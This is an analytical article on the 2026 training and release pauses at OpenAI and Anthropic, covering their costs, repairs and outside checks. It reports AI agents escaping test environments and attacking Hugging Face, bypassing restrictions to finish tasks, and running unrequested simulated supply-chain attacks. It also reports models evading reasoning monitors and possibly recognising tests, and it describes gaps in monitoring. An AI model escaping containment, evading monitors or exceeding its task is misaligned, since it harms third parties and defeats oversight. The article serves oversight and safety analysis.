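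The difference may have little to do with whether training or release was paused. Two of the longest release holds date from 2019 and 2022, while no training pause before 2026 is on record. The triggers also differ, since incidents at least partly prompted all four finished training pauses but are not known to have prompted any of the release holds. The time counted as a release hold can also include ordinary launch preparation, or months in which selected customers already had the model. Anthropic's late start to pretraining may soon weaken the pattern, since a six-week delay would be longer than any finished training pause.

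## What a pause costs, measured against development timelines

A developer that pauses may lose part of its lead over rivals, and revenue with it. Its researchers may also lose working time. For the public, the pause may delay dangerous capabilities, as advocates of slower development hope. The same pause can use up much of a company's lead but barely delay dangerous AI. People who disagree about whether six weeks is a long pause are therefore sometimes comparing it with different things, either the company's lead or the time until dangerous AI arrives.

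### Converting days into progress

The simplest estimate assumes that all progress stops during the pause and then resumes at the old rate, so the developer loses the growth that would have happened in between. METR tracks growth by the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) estimated that the time horizon was doubling roughly every four months, or 122 days. At that rate, a pause of *d* days forgoes growth of 2^(*d*/122) − 1, as a fraction of the time horizon when the pause began.

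Over six weeks, that comes to a 27 percent increase. If the best model at the start of the pause could handle ten-hour tasks, the best model at the end would handle 12.7-hour tasks.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, gives METR's older estimate as a doubling every seven months and the newer pace as about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Growth over six weeks is 15 percent at the older pace and 30 percent at the newer one.

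Comparing a pause with the time that separates companies helps show how much ground the pausing company loses to its rivals, which a growth figure doesn't show. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has estimated that models spend a median of about seven weeks at the top of its capability index. Amodei wrote in November, in the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A newer estimate, from ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind. In the table, "a few months" means three.

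| Pause | Growth forgone (four-month doubling) | Share of seven weeks at the top | Share of a three-month US gap | Share of a gap of six to seven months to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days (OpenAI, September training pause) | 6% | 22% | 12% | 5–6% |
| 14 days (OpenAI, RL pause) | 8% | 29% | 15% | 7–8% |
| 27 days (OpenAI, Astra) | 17% | 55% | 30% | 13–15% |
| Six weeks (Anthropic, late pretraining) | 27% | 86% | 46% | 20–23% |
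| Four months (Anthropic, Mythos) | 100% | 249% | 133% | 57–67% |

By these calculations, OpenAI's two training pauses were minor setbacks. Six weeks is almost as long as a typical model remains the leading model, and four months is longer than the assumed gap between American rivals.

The seven-week figure probably measures commercial standing better than technical lead, because developers have stronger models than the ones they sell. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three unreleased models at Anthropic whose training had finished in July, August–September and September–October. A company in that position can lose first place among released models and still have a better unreleased one.

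### Why the true loss is usually smaller

If a developer stopped all work for six weeks and then resumed where it had left off, its later models would arrive six weeks late. None of the 2026 pauses stopped all work, so each pause's length has to be multiplied by the share of progress that stopped. If the halted work accounted for 30 percent of a developer's progress, a 14-day pause would delay its later models by about four days, and the growth forgone would be about 2 percent instead of 8 percent. Developers don't publish that share, so outsiders can calculate only an upper bound on the delay.

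Anthropic's record suggests that a pause can delay a model by much less than the length of the pause. In late July, Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. The pause may have slowed one of the models METR identified, but that model still finished training in August or September.

A developer can hold back a release without losing any research time. The 100 percent in the table for Mythos therefore measures the growth that general customers went without, not how far Anthropic's research fell behind. ChinaTalk does not count longer release holds as pacing, because capabilities continue to grow at the same speed inside the company.

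A pause can delay development by more than its own length if the developer has to redo work afterwards, as OpenAI did when it abandoned the training run that had reached the internet in September. Repairs can also slow research after the pause is over. OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter security standards had required substantial engineering and caused "significant costs and delays" to frontier research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The figures in the table are upper limits on the time lost to the pause itself and don't include delays from repairs.

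How much lead a company loses also depends on its rivals' delays. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thinks safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about six weeks in the autumn. If he is right, Anthropic's late start roughly restores the earlier gap between the two companies. His figure is only an impression. OpenAI's two dated training pauses add up to 25 days, and some work continued during them.

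Chinese developers may also slow down when American ones do, because they save effort by following. They can train on the outputs of American models (a practice called distillation), copy methods that American companies have already proven, and buy similar training data more cheaply. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. If American companies held each model back for six more months, Chinese companies would wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, and the gap between the two sides' best models might hardly change.

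This argument is stronger for release holds than for training pauses. During a hold, rivals can't copy the model, and its developer keeps working. A training pause gives rivals time to catch up with models they can already study. ChinaTalk expects restrictions on American computing power or research methods to shrink the lead, though probably not eliminate it. The argument matters little for competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, which, as far as outsiders know, rely much less on copying each other's released models.

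### The delay to dangerous capabilities

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and campaigns to slow it, judges a pause by its effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Its *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. By that standard, a pause achieves nothing if one company loses its lead but AI still reaches that level on the day it would have without the pause.

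On 1 December 2026, the group published *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), which used its computer model of AI progress to estimate how far each of Anthropic's new measures would postpone two milestones. The earlier is an AI as good as the best human AI researchers, which could fully automate AI research. The later is an AI that could do nearly all white-collar work. For the late start to pretraining, Lifland gives a single figure for the arrival of dangerous capabilities. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) made a comparable estimate for a much stronger measure, a cap on the computing power that developers may spend on improving capabilities.

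| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days (dangerous capabilities in general) | No separate figure |
| 14-day waiting period, kept throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year (start of an "intelligence explosion") | No separate figure |

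Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes, and he calls those for the 60–90-day period highly uncertain. The figures also rest on generous assumptions. He assumed that the longer waiting period began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so developers could presumably use many minor updates in research immediately. The 14-day estimate depends on the rule staying in force throughout "takeoff", the period in which AI does more and more of the work of improving AI. Anthropic has promised only a trial, and if its rivals don't adopt the rule, one of them could reach the milestones first.

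In Lifland's model, the six-week delay sets Anthropic back by only 2 to 3 days, mainly because its research continues. The company can still look for better training methods and apply more RL to its existing models, which can still help its researchers. It loses the extra help that the next model would have given them during the six weeks. A setback of 2 to 3 days means that research runs about 5 to 7 percent slower over that period. This seems plausible for a company that already has several strong models, though Lifland thinks the true setback is slightly longer than his model indicates.

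The delay to pretraining also happens only once, whereas the waiting period applies to each new model that advances the frontier, so a 14-day rule can postpone dangerous capabilities several times as long as a six-week delay. The total delay is shorter than the sum of the waits because people and older models keep working during each one. By Lifland's estimate, the rule delays the first milestone by about the length of a single wait and the second by about twice that. The second delay may be longer because AI would do nearly all the research by then, so keeping the newest model out of it would slow progress more.

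Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial". He and Lifland can both be right, because he is measuring a developer's lead over its rivals while Lifland is measuring when dangerous AI arrives. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival and releases its next model six weeks late, it loses nearly half its lead. Dangerous AI might still arrive only a few days later, whether Anthropic or the rival builds it.

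Amodei argues that Anthropic's lead also matters for safety, because other companies copy its safety practices and this works better when Anthropic is ahead. He concedes that it works to some extent from behind, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If he is right about the copying, losing the lead would hurt the public as well as Anthropic, but nobody seems to have estimated how much.

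In September, Amodei wrote that an "extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Six weeks is 6 to 12 percent of that time, and two to three days is less than 1 percent. The longer waiting period, at 3.5 to 5 months for the later milestone, would provide 15 to 42 percent. It is the only one of his measures in the table that would come near the time he described, and it requires a law that Congress has not passed.

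### Revenue, staff and computing power

A training pause has little immediate effect on revenue, because existing products keep selling. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released new models in September and November, around the time it called for caution. The developer loses revenue later, when it has no successor to release. Anthropic could probably absorb a gap of a few weeks, but not one of half a year, because it depends so heavily on recent models.

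A release hold costs money sooner, because the developer has already paid for a model it can't fully sell. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release something better and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. Some of those losses can outlast the hold, since a customer that has rebuilt its software around a rival's model may not return. No developer has published the revenue it lost through a pause.

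Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that at other times it hasn't. The four-month hold on Mythos is the most likely example of a large loss, unless the shortage of computing power would have forced most of the delay anyway.

Anthropic's share price is a poor measure of what the delay cost. Tech Trenches reports that the shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the six-week delay made headlines, and concludes that investors did not see it as a cost. But index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei also wrote in his essay on the delay that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own wherever it could, and that Claude had sped up this work.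 Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. Investors may have bought Anthropic because of the software news and ignored the delay.

Anthropic may lose more research time to staff transfers than to the late start. Mynavi News reports that in recent months the company has moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. It has also begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. Neither the transfers nor the cluster requirement has to end in January. If the transfers last, they will slow capabilities research for longer than six weeks, though some of these employees would have been less busy anyway without a pretraining run.

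Monitoring is an ongoing expense for OpenAI. Help Net Security reports that its expanded system adds an estimated 20 percent to the inference compute being monitored. Classifiers check the model's activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The system covers RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. The 20 percent applies only to the monitored work, so if that work took up a tenth of OpenAI's computing budget, monitoring would add 2 percent to the total.

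A developer that delays a training run can also use the computing power reserved for it to serve customers, run experiments, apply RL to older models or do safety research. The choice matters a good deal because extra experiments would make up for part of the delay. Larsen and Dean describe an invented developer that uses 64 percent of its computing power for capabilities research, 19 percent for customers and 4 percent for other research, including safety. In their slower version, capabilities research falls to 19 percent, while customers get 51 percent and other research gets 11 percent. Such a company would grow less capable over time but could sell more of what it already had.

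Figures are scarce. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic devoted about 6 percent of its AI research compute to safety during one week in July. Anthropic calls this a conservative estimate and notes that some safety research relies more on people than on chips. It doesn't appear to have published a figure for the pretraining delay, when the share should be higher if the company is using the time as Amodei describes.

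Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, analyses this choice with an economic model. A developer divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers, and a regulator limits how much service customers lose and how late each capability may arrive. If the developer takes computing power for safety from customers, capabilities arrive on the original dates. Taking it from capabilities research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time but also makes customers wait longer for better models.

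In Gan's main scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety work early on cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is lower. Delaying development by cutting capabilities research as well lowers the probability by no more than one further percentage point, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the safety work. This offers little support for a pause in which the developer simply waits. But Gan assumes both the initial danger and the rate at which computing power turns into safety knowledge. Gan also limits the burden on customers, and a longer delay than that limit allows might help more.

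### Whether a week now costs more

On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Its staff had spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing researchers for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index had been growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's broader judgement of about twice the earlier rate had a range of 1.3 to 3. Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

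If the central estimate is right, Anthropic would now give up as much progress in a complete six-week stop as it would have in a 12-week stop at the older pace. Across METR's range, the equivalent is about 8 to 18 weeks. OpenAI's 11-day pause would be equivalent to 22 days if OpenAI had sped up by as much, but METR studied only Anthropic.

Doubling the percentages in the earlier table as well would be a mistake. The four-month doubling time already reflects some of the recent acceleration (METR's older figure was seven months), so this would partly count the same speed-up twice. The doubling time also describes growth in the length of tasks, not in an index score.

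METR estimates that about 80 percent of the speed-up comes from using AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though it considers the estimate very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

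The headline figure is open to doubt. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which may be where AI improves fastest. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of this. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of the conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

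Outsiders would have had trouble seeing the acceleration, which is clear only when internal models are included. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Such an observer may therefore underestimate what a developer gives up by pausing its research.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),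 METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development, by the time it reaches this point. The company is using the six-week delay partly to protect its weights, which would help it catch up with that plan. Amodei doesn't seem to have given this as a reason, but it would explain why Anthropic accepted the delay just as each lost week was starting to set its development back further.

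When AI progress is faster, a developer gives up more of it during a two-week pause, but engineers still need the same two weeks to rebuild a test environment. The same 80,000 Hours article adds that each new model arrives sooner than the last, which leaves less time to check it before it starts helping to build its successor. AI may speed up repairs too, and OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon. But METR measured progress in capabilities, and there seems to be no comparable measurement for safety work.

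### Are these pauses too short to matter?

Critics can argue that a few weeks make no difference to the main problem, which is that nobody knows how to make a highly capable AI reliably safe. Lifland does not believe that researchers, even with AI's help, are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. On this view, the difference between 11 days and six weeks is trivial, and even a year is useful only for arranging something longer. Larsen and Dean say the same about their own proposal.

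Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, adds that developers may stop too late. He compares waiting to pause until a model is dangerous with driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes might be weaker than expected. He also argues that no one yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. If so, a developer that pauses until it has such a case will either wait a very long time or resume with a weak one, and commercial pressure favours resuming.

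Most of the pauses of 2026 were meant only to give developers time for specific repairs. A developer that finds a gap in its network restrictions needs enough time to close the gap and test the result, which need not take months. Extending OpenAI's September pause from 11 days to 60 would have delayed its next model further, but it would have made the network safer only if the engineers had more faults to find. The length of such a pause should be judged against the time the repair takes, not by how much the pause delays advanced AI.

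This answers the critics only where the fault is known and someone can test the repair. Misaligned behaviour is different, because a developer can train a model to stop doing something without knowing why it did it. Anthropic's six-week delay covers both kinds of work. Protecting its weights better is an engineering project that could make real progress in that time, but improving alignment has no obvious end point. Amodei has allowed for this by saying the delay could be extended, though Anthropic would then lose more of its lead.

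Lifland also sees some value in short measures as practice. He thinks Anthropic could use a 14-day wait to learn how to keep a new model out of capabilities research, and what its staff can find out about the model in the meantime. The company would then be better prepared if it later needed to wait 60 to 90 days.

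## What the pauses changed, and what outsiders could check

A pause that hardly delays dangerous AI can still make a developer's models safer if staff use the time to fix a problem. This is easiest to argue after a model has escaped its test environment. Other runs may depend on the same faulty restriction, which would give models more chances to escape. Stopping those runs removes that danger while engineers work on the fault. Reinforcement learning also strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, so if a model sometimes earns rewards by getting round a restriction, further training may make it more likely to do so again.

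A pause can also get repairs done sooner. In August, OpenAI's research teams could not restart much of their work until it met new security requirements, so they had a strong reason to make the changes quickly. If training had continued, they might have put off the changes for months.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that researchers can now make better use of the time. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks and researchers could learn little from them about such behaviour. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study.

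A short pause can be a real safety measure, but a developer could also spend two weeks on useful security work unrelated to the fault it found. Judging a particular pause requires knowing whether the work addressed the finding that caused it, whether the developer had stated a condition for ending it, and whether anyone else confirmed the result.

### Whether the work addressed the finding

OpenAI's work after the Hugging Face break-in addressed the failure fairly directly. Its agents had broken out of a test environment, and OpenAI says it then required stronger isolation for any job that runs code written by a model. It also says it removed shared services that might be vulnerable and separated riskier jobs more thoroughly from the internet, with controls meant to stop an agent from getting online by compromising a single service. Like most claims about work done during pauses, these come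 from the company itself.

The break-in also exposed a gap in monitoring. OpenAI had focused on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It then extended monitoring to more of these runs and set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. Staff have another 30 minutes to dismiss the most serious alerts, so up to an hour could pass between detection and a stop even if everyone met the targets.

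On 1 September, OpenAI added that, according to its later tests, the safeguards it already used on its products in July would have prevented the break-in. If so, the company had the tools it needed but had not applied them to its research. Two weeks is a plausible time to extend an existing system to more runs, but would be very short for inventing one.

The finding about Astra was different because it concerned what the model could do. On 7 August, OpenAI listed new controls, including better protection for the model's weights, isolated test environments, and tighter limits on tools and networks. By September, it was also reporting that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests when testers used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by about four-fifths, from 41 to 8.5 percent. An attacker can keep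 trying, however, and OpenAI relies on further safeguards to catch some of the remaining attempts.

OpenAI's work on the long-horizon model may be the best example of a response that suited the problem. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, quotes the company's statement that it created new evaluations from the behaviour it had observed, and OpenAI later replayed some of the original situations. Another change looks weaker. According to IT Brief New Zealand, a technology news site, when the monitor pauses a session, the user can review the case and decide whether the model should continue. The user presumably wants the task finished, so a reviewer from another team would be a better check.

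Anthropic said it delayed pretraining to protect the model's weights and improve alignment. The delay did not follow a bad finding, so the company's work can only be compared with those aims. Mathur reports that Amodei claims staff have fixed over 18,000 security issues inside Anthropic. The company says that, besides moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, it is improving its training data and environments and checking major new training methods for safety before adopting them.

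These measures fit the aims, but the figure of 18,000 issues is weak evidence of how much safer Anthropic is. Anthropic does not appear to have said how many of the issues were serious. A flaw that would let a thief copy the weights and an outdated piece of office software could each count as one issue. Amodei said the total was typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry, so it may reflect the power of the search tools as much as the state of Anthropic's security. The delay also can't account for most of the repairs, because Anthropic had already made them by 30 November, when the delay had lasted at most a month.

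Alignment work is harder to match to a specific evaluation result. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed OpenAI's decision to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily fix the cause. Developers would need evidence that the improvement holds outside those tests.

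### Whether there was a condition for ending the pause

A developer that has not said in advance what would end a pause can resume when its schedule gets tight and declare the safeguards adequate. Nobody outside OpenAI could have checked the two-week RL pause against a condition for ending it, because the company announced the pause only after it was over.

OpenAI said in August that it wanted more evidence of alignment before resuming its largest RL run, but when it restarted the run, it referred to new requirements for the training environment. It may well have had the evidence too, but outsiders cannot tell.

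The September pause came closest to having a proper condition for ending, because OpenAI said during the pause that it needed to close a network gap and do more red-teaming. Teams of AI agents did the red-teaming by trying to break out of their restricted environments, according to The Straits Times. One sensible rule would have been to continue the red-teaming until new attempts found nothing. OpenAI doesn't seem to have said whether it did this or only fixed what the agents had found by 1 October.

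Anthropic's condition for starting its next pretraining run is looser, and Tech Trenches objects that the company alone decides when the condition is met. A usable condition can be simple. For example, before restoring access to the long-horizon model, OpenAI could have announced that its safeguards had to catch 95 percent of the replayed misbehaviour. Any such threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but readers could have compared the result with it.

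### What happened after training resumed

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest RL run, a research model got onto the internet. By 28 September, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in tests. The company had judged GPT-6 Astra fit for release weeks earlier, so the newer version was apparently less aligned.

One reading is that the August pause did not fix the problem. OpenAI had used the pause to harden its research environments and test them with attacks, but a model soon escaped from one. The model would also still bypass a restriction to finish its task. OpenAI relies on monitoring, alignment and security as safeguards, and at least the last two failed in September.

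The September security failure may have differed somewhat from the one OpenAI had worked on. The Straits Times attributes the escape to a configuration error. Controls that hold when one service is compromised don't necessarily help when a setting is wrong from the start, because the agent doesn't need to compromise anything. OpenAI had also only "started implementing" its new requirements by mid-August, so they may not yet have covered this run. But the August tests were supposed to find weaknesses of this kind, so either they missed this one or it appeared later.

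The other reading is that the stronger checks caught what earlier ones would have missed. In July, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. In September, its monitoring raised an alert, and staff stopped the run within hours of seeing it, which was an improvement even though the automatic stop had failed. OpenAI says it also raised its alignment thresholds during the August pause. GPT-6.1 Astra may therefore have failed a standard that earlier models did not have to meet, and it failed before any customer could use it.

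The September incident supports both readings. OpenAI had become better at noticing an escape but still not good enough at preventing one. The GPT-6.1 Astra case is less informative, because OpenAI has not published the tests the model failed or said whether they were new. The 23-day interval also proves little by itself, because OpenAI does not appear to have said whether the run that went wrong in September was the large run it restarted in August.

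Counting incidents won't show whether the pause helped either. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, after a broad review prompted by the July break-in. A company that looks harder will find more incidents, even if its models are behaving better. OpenAI could learn more by running the monitoring system it had in July on the records of the September escape. If that system would have missed the escape, the pause brought a definite improvement in monitoring. OpenAI made a similar comparison when it tested its product safeguards against the Hugging Face attack.

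### What outside testers found

Outsiders can inspect one result of the September pause. OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, while testing the company's defences. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without realising it was a security problem, and had not released a new version. After OpenAI told them, they released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. This confirms that the exercise found at least one real weakness, and the fix protects many people outside OpenAI, but outsiders can't tell from it how secure OpenAI's own research environment became.

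The evidence on Astra's behaviour is less reassuring. On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

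UK AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Customers use Astra with those classifiers on, so the results do not show how often the product would do this. They are more relevant to how the model itself tends to behave, which matters if a safeguard fails or somebody leaves it off. The rates also come from one set of simulated tasks and can't be applied to ordinary work.

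OpenAI's own tests had ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to attack the systems around a hacking task | 56% | 0% | OpenAI |
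| Completed supply-chain attacks outside the task | 6.3% | 29.2% | UK AISI |

The difference has several possible explanations. OpenAI may have trained Astra to behave well in situations resembling the July break-in without changing how it behaves elsewhere, which is the danger Barez described. Astra is also a much better hacker than Sol. If Sol often tried to attack and failed, a count of completed attacks would understate how willing it was to attack. Or Astra may sometimes have recognised that OpenAI was testing it. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that such awareness limits what its alignment results can show.

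The same system card includes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra could therefore behave better than Sol in routine work and still be more dangerous in unusual situations.

Even if OpenAI had run 100 tests without a single attempt, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, which would mean about 30 attempts among 1,000 agents. In its September post, OpenAI did not give the number of tests or say whether it had tested groups of agents working together, like the group that carried out the July attack. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that testing each agent alone cannot always predict how a group will behave.

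OpenAI seems to have known about outside results of this kind when it ended the release hold. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the system card described independent tests with simulated supply-chain attacks, while the launch announcement omitted those tests and presented Astra as far better behaved than Sol. Socket sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in drawing attention to them. Still, customers who read only the announcement got a one-sided account of what the delay had achieved.

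The most direct outside check on OpenAI's safeguards came from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring or exceed their permissions. They also estimated that only 75 to 94 percent of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, as CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports.

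METR and Redwood assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so their findings describe the monitoring before OpenAI expanded it. OpenAI received a 61-page report and says the findings helped it strengthen its safeguards. It also says it has repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs when they published their summary on 22 October, so outsiders have a fairly good independent account of the weaknesses but must rely on OpenAI's statements about the repairs.

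Readers also can't tell how much the public summary leaves out, because OpenAI could remove sensitive information and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. The reviewers said they expected future reviews to be more open.

OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, at least when testers told them to try. It had not seen the models hide their reasoning inside ordinary text, and it thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The finding still matters because wider monitoring was one of the main improvements OpenAI made during the August pause.

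### What embedded evaluators can see

One-off tests leave long gaps between an incident, a repair and an outside opinion. Embedded evaluators could shorten those gaps. In his September essay, Amodei wanted such evaluators to report incidents, check whether a company keeps its safety commitments and help assess how it trains its models. He also called them the key to verifying promises about the pace of development, which would seem to include a promise to delay the start of a training run.

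Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can remove information in a few narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that, in Anthropic's view, evaluators need to know how models were trained and how their safeguards work, in addition to testing the finished product.

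On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for the first phase of its own programme. The company says in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that the assessors can see some of the resources its researchers use, including unfinished models, training data and monitoring systems. Each assessor has its own subject and terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is the source for some of the limits in the table. The article is critical of OpenAI, and the magazine's parent organisation is suing the company.

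| Developer | Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in the largest RL run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Lasts four months; OpenAI can withhold some information and chooses which staff take part |
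| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish findings |

Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to give outside assessors nearly the same access as an employee. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of that promise. Under the publication terms, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, which is a useful protection.

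The published terms don't let an evaluator order, extend or end a pause at either company, and they don't seem to require an evaluator to confirm a pause's dates. METR's work at OpenAI comes closest to such a role, because the company held back its largest RL run in August and METR will now be examining such a run. OpenAI describes the assessments as a complement to its safety cases. Assessors can't veto a run, but their doubts might persuade one of the employees who can.

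METR could probably confirm a delay at Anthropic without any new powers. When it studied how fast the company's models were improving, it published the approximate months in which three unreleased models finished training. With similar access, it could see whether pretraining of the next model really starts in January and what the earlier plan was. But Anthropic considers some information about its training and computing power commercially sensitive, so it might try to remove the dates.

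Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He says they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and will inevitably miss things. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week and hoped others would copy it. Judging whether Anthropic's safeguards are ready could take months, so Krell's objection is serious there. It has much less force for the dates of a pause, because one person with the right access could check them in a day.

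In September, Amodei defined pacing as making sure that companies take adequate time over safety and that outside evaluators confirm that they do. He doesn't appear to have given METR a role in deciding whether Anthropic is ready to start pretraining in January. METR could still publish the planned and actual start dates and say whether it thinks the company met its security and alignment aims. Anthropic would lose very little by allowing this, because it could keep the size of the run and the design of the model secret.

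## Pauses as signals to investors, rivals and governments

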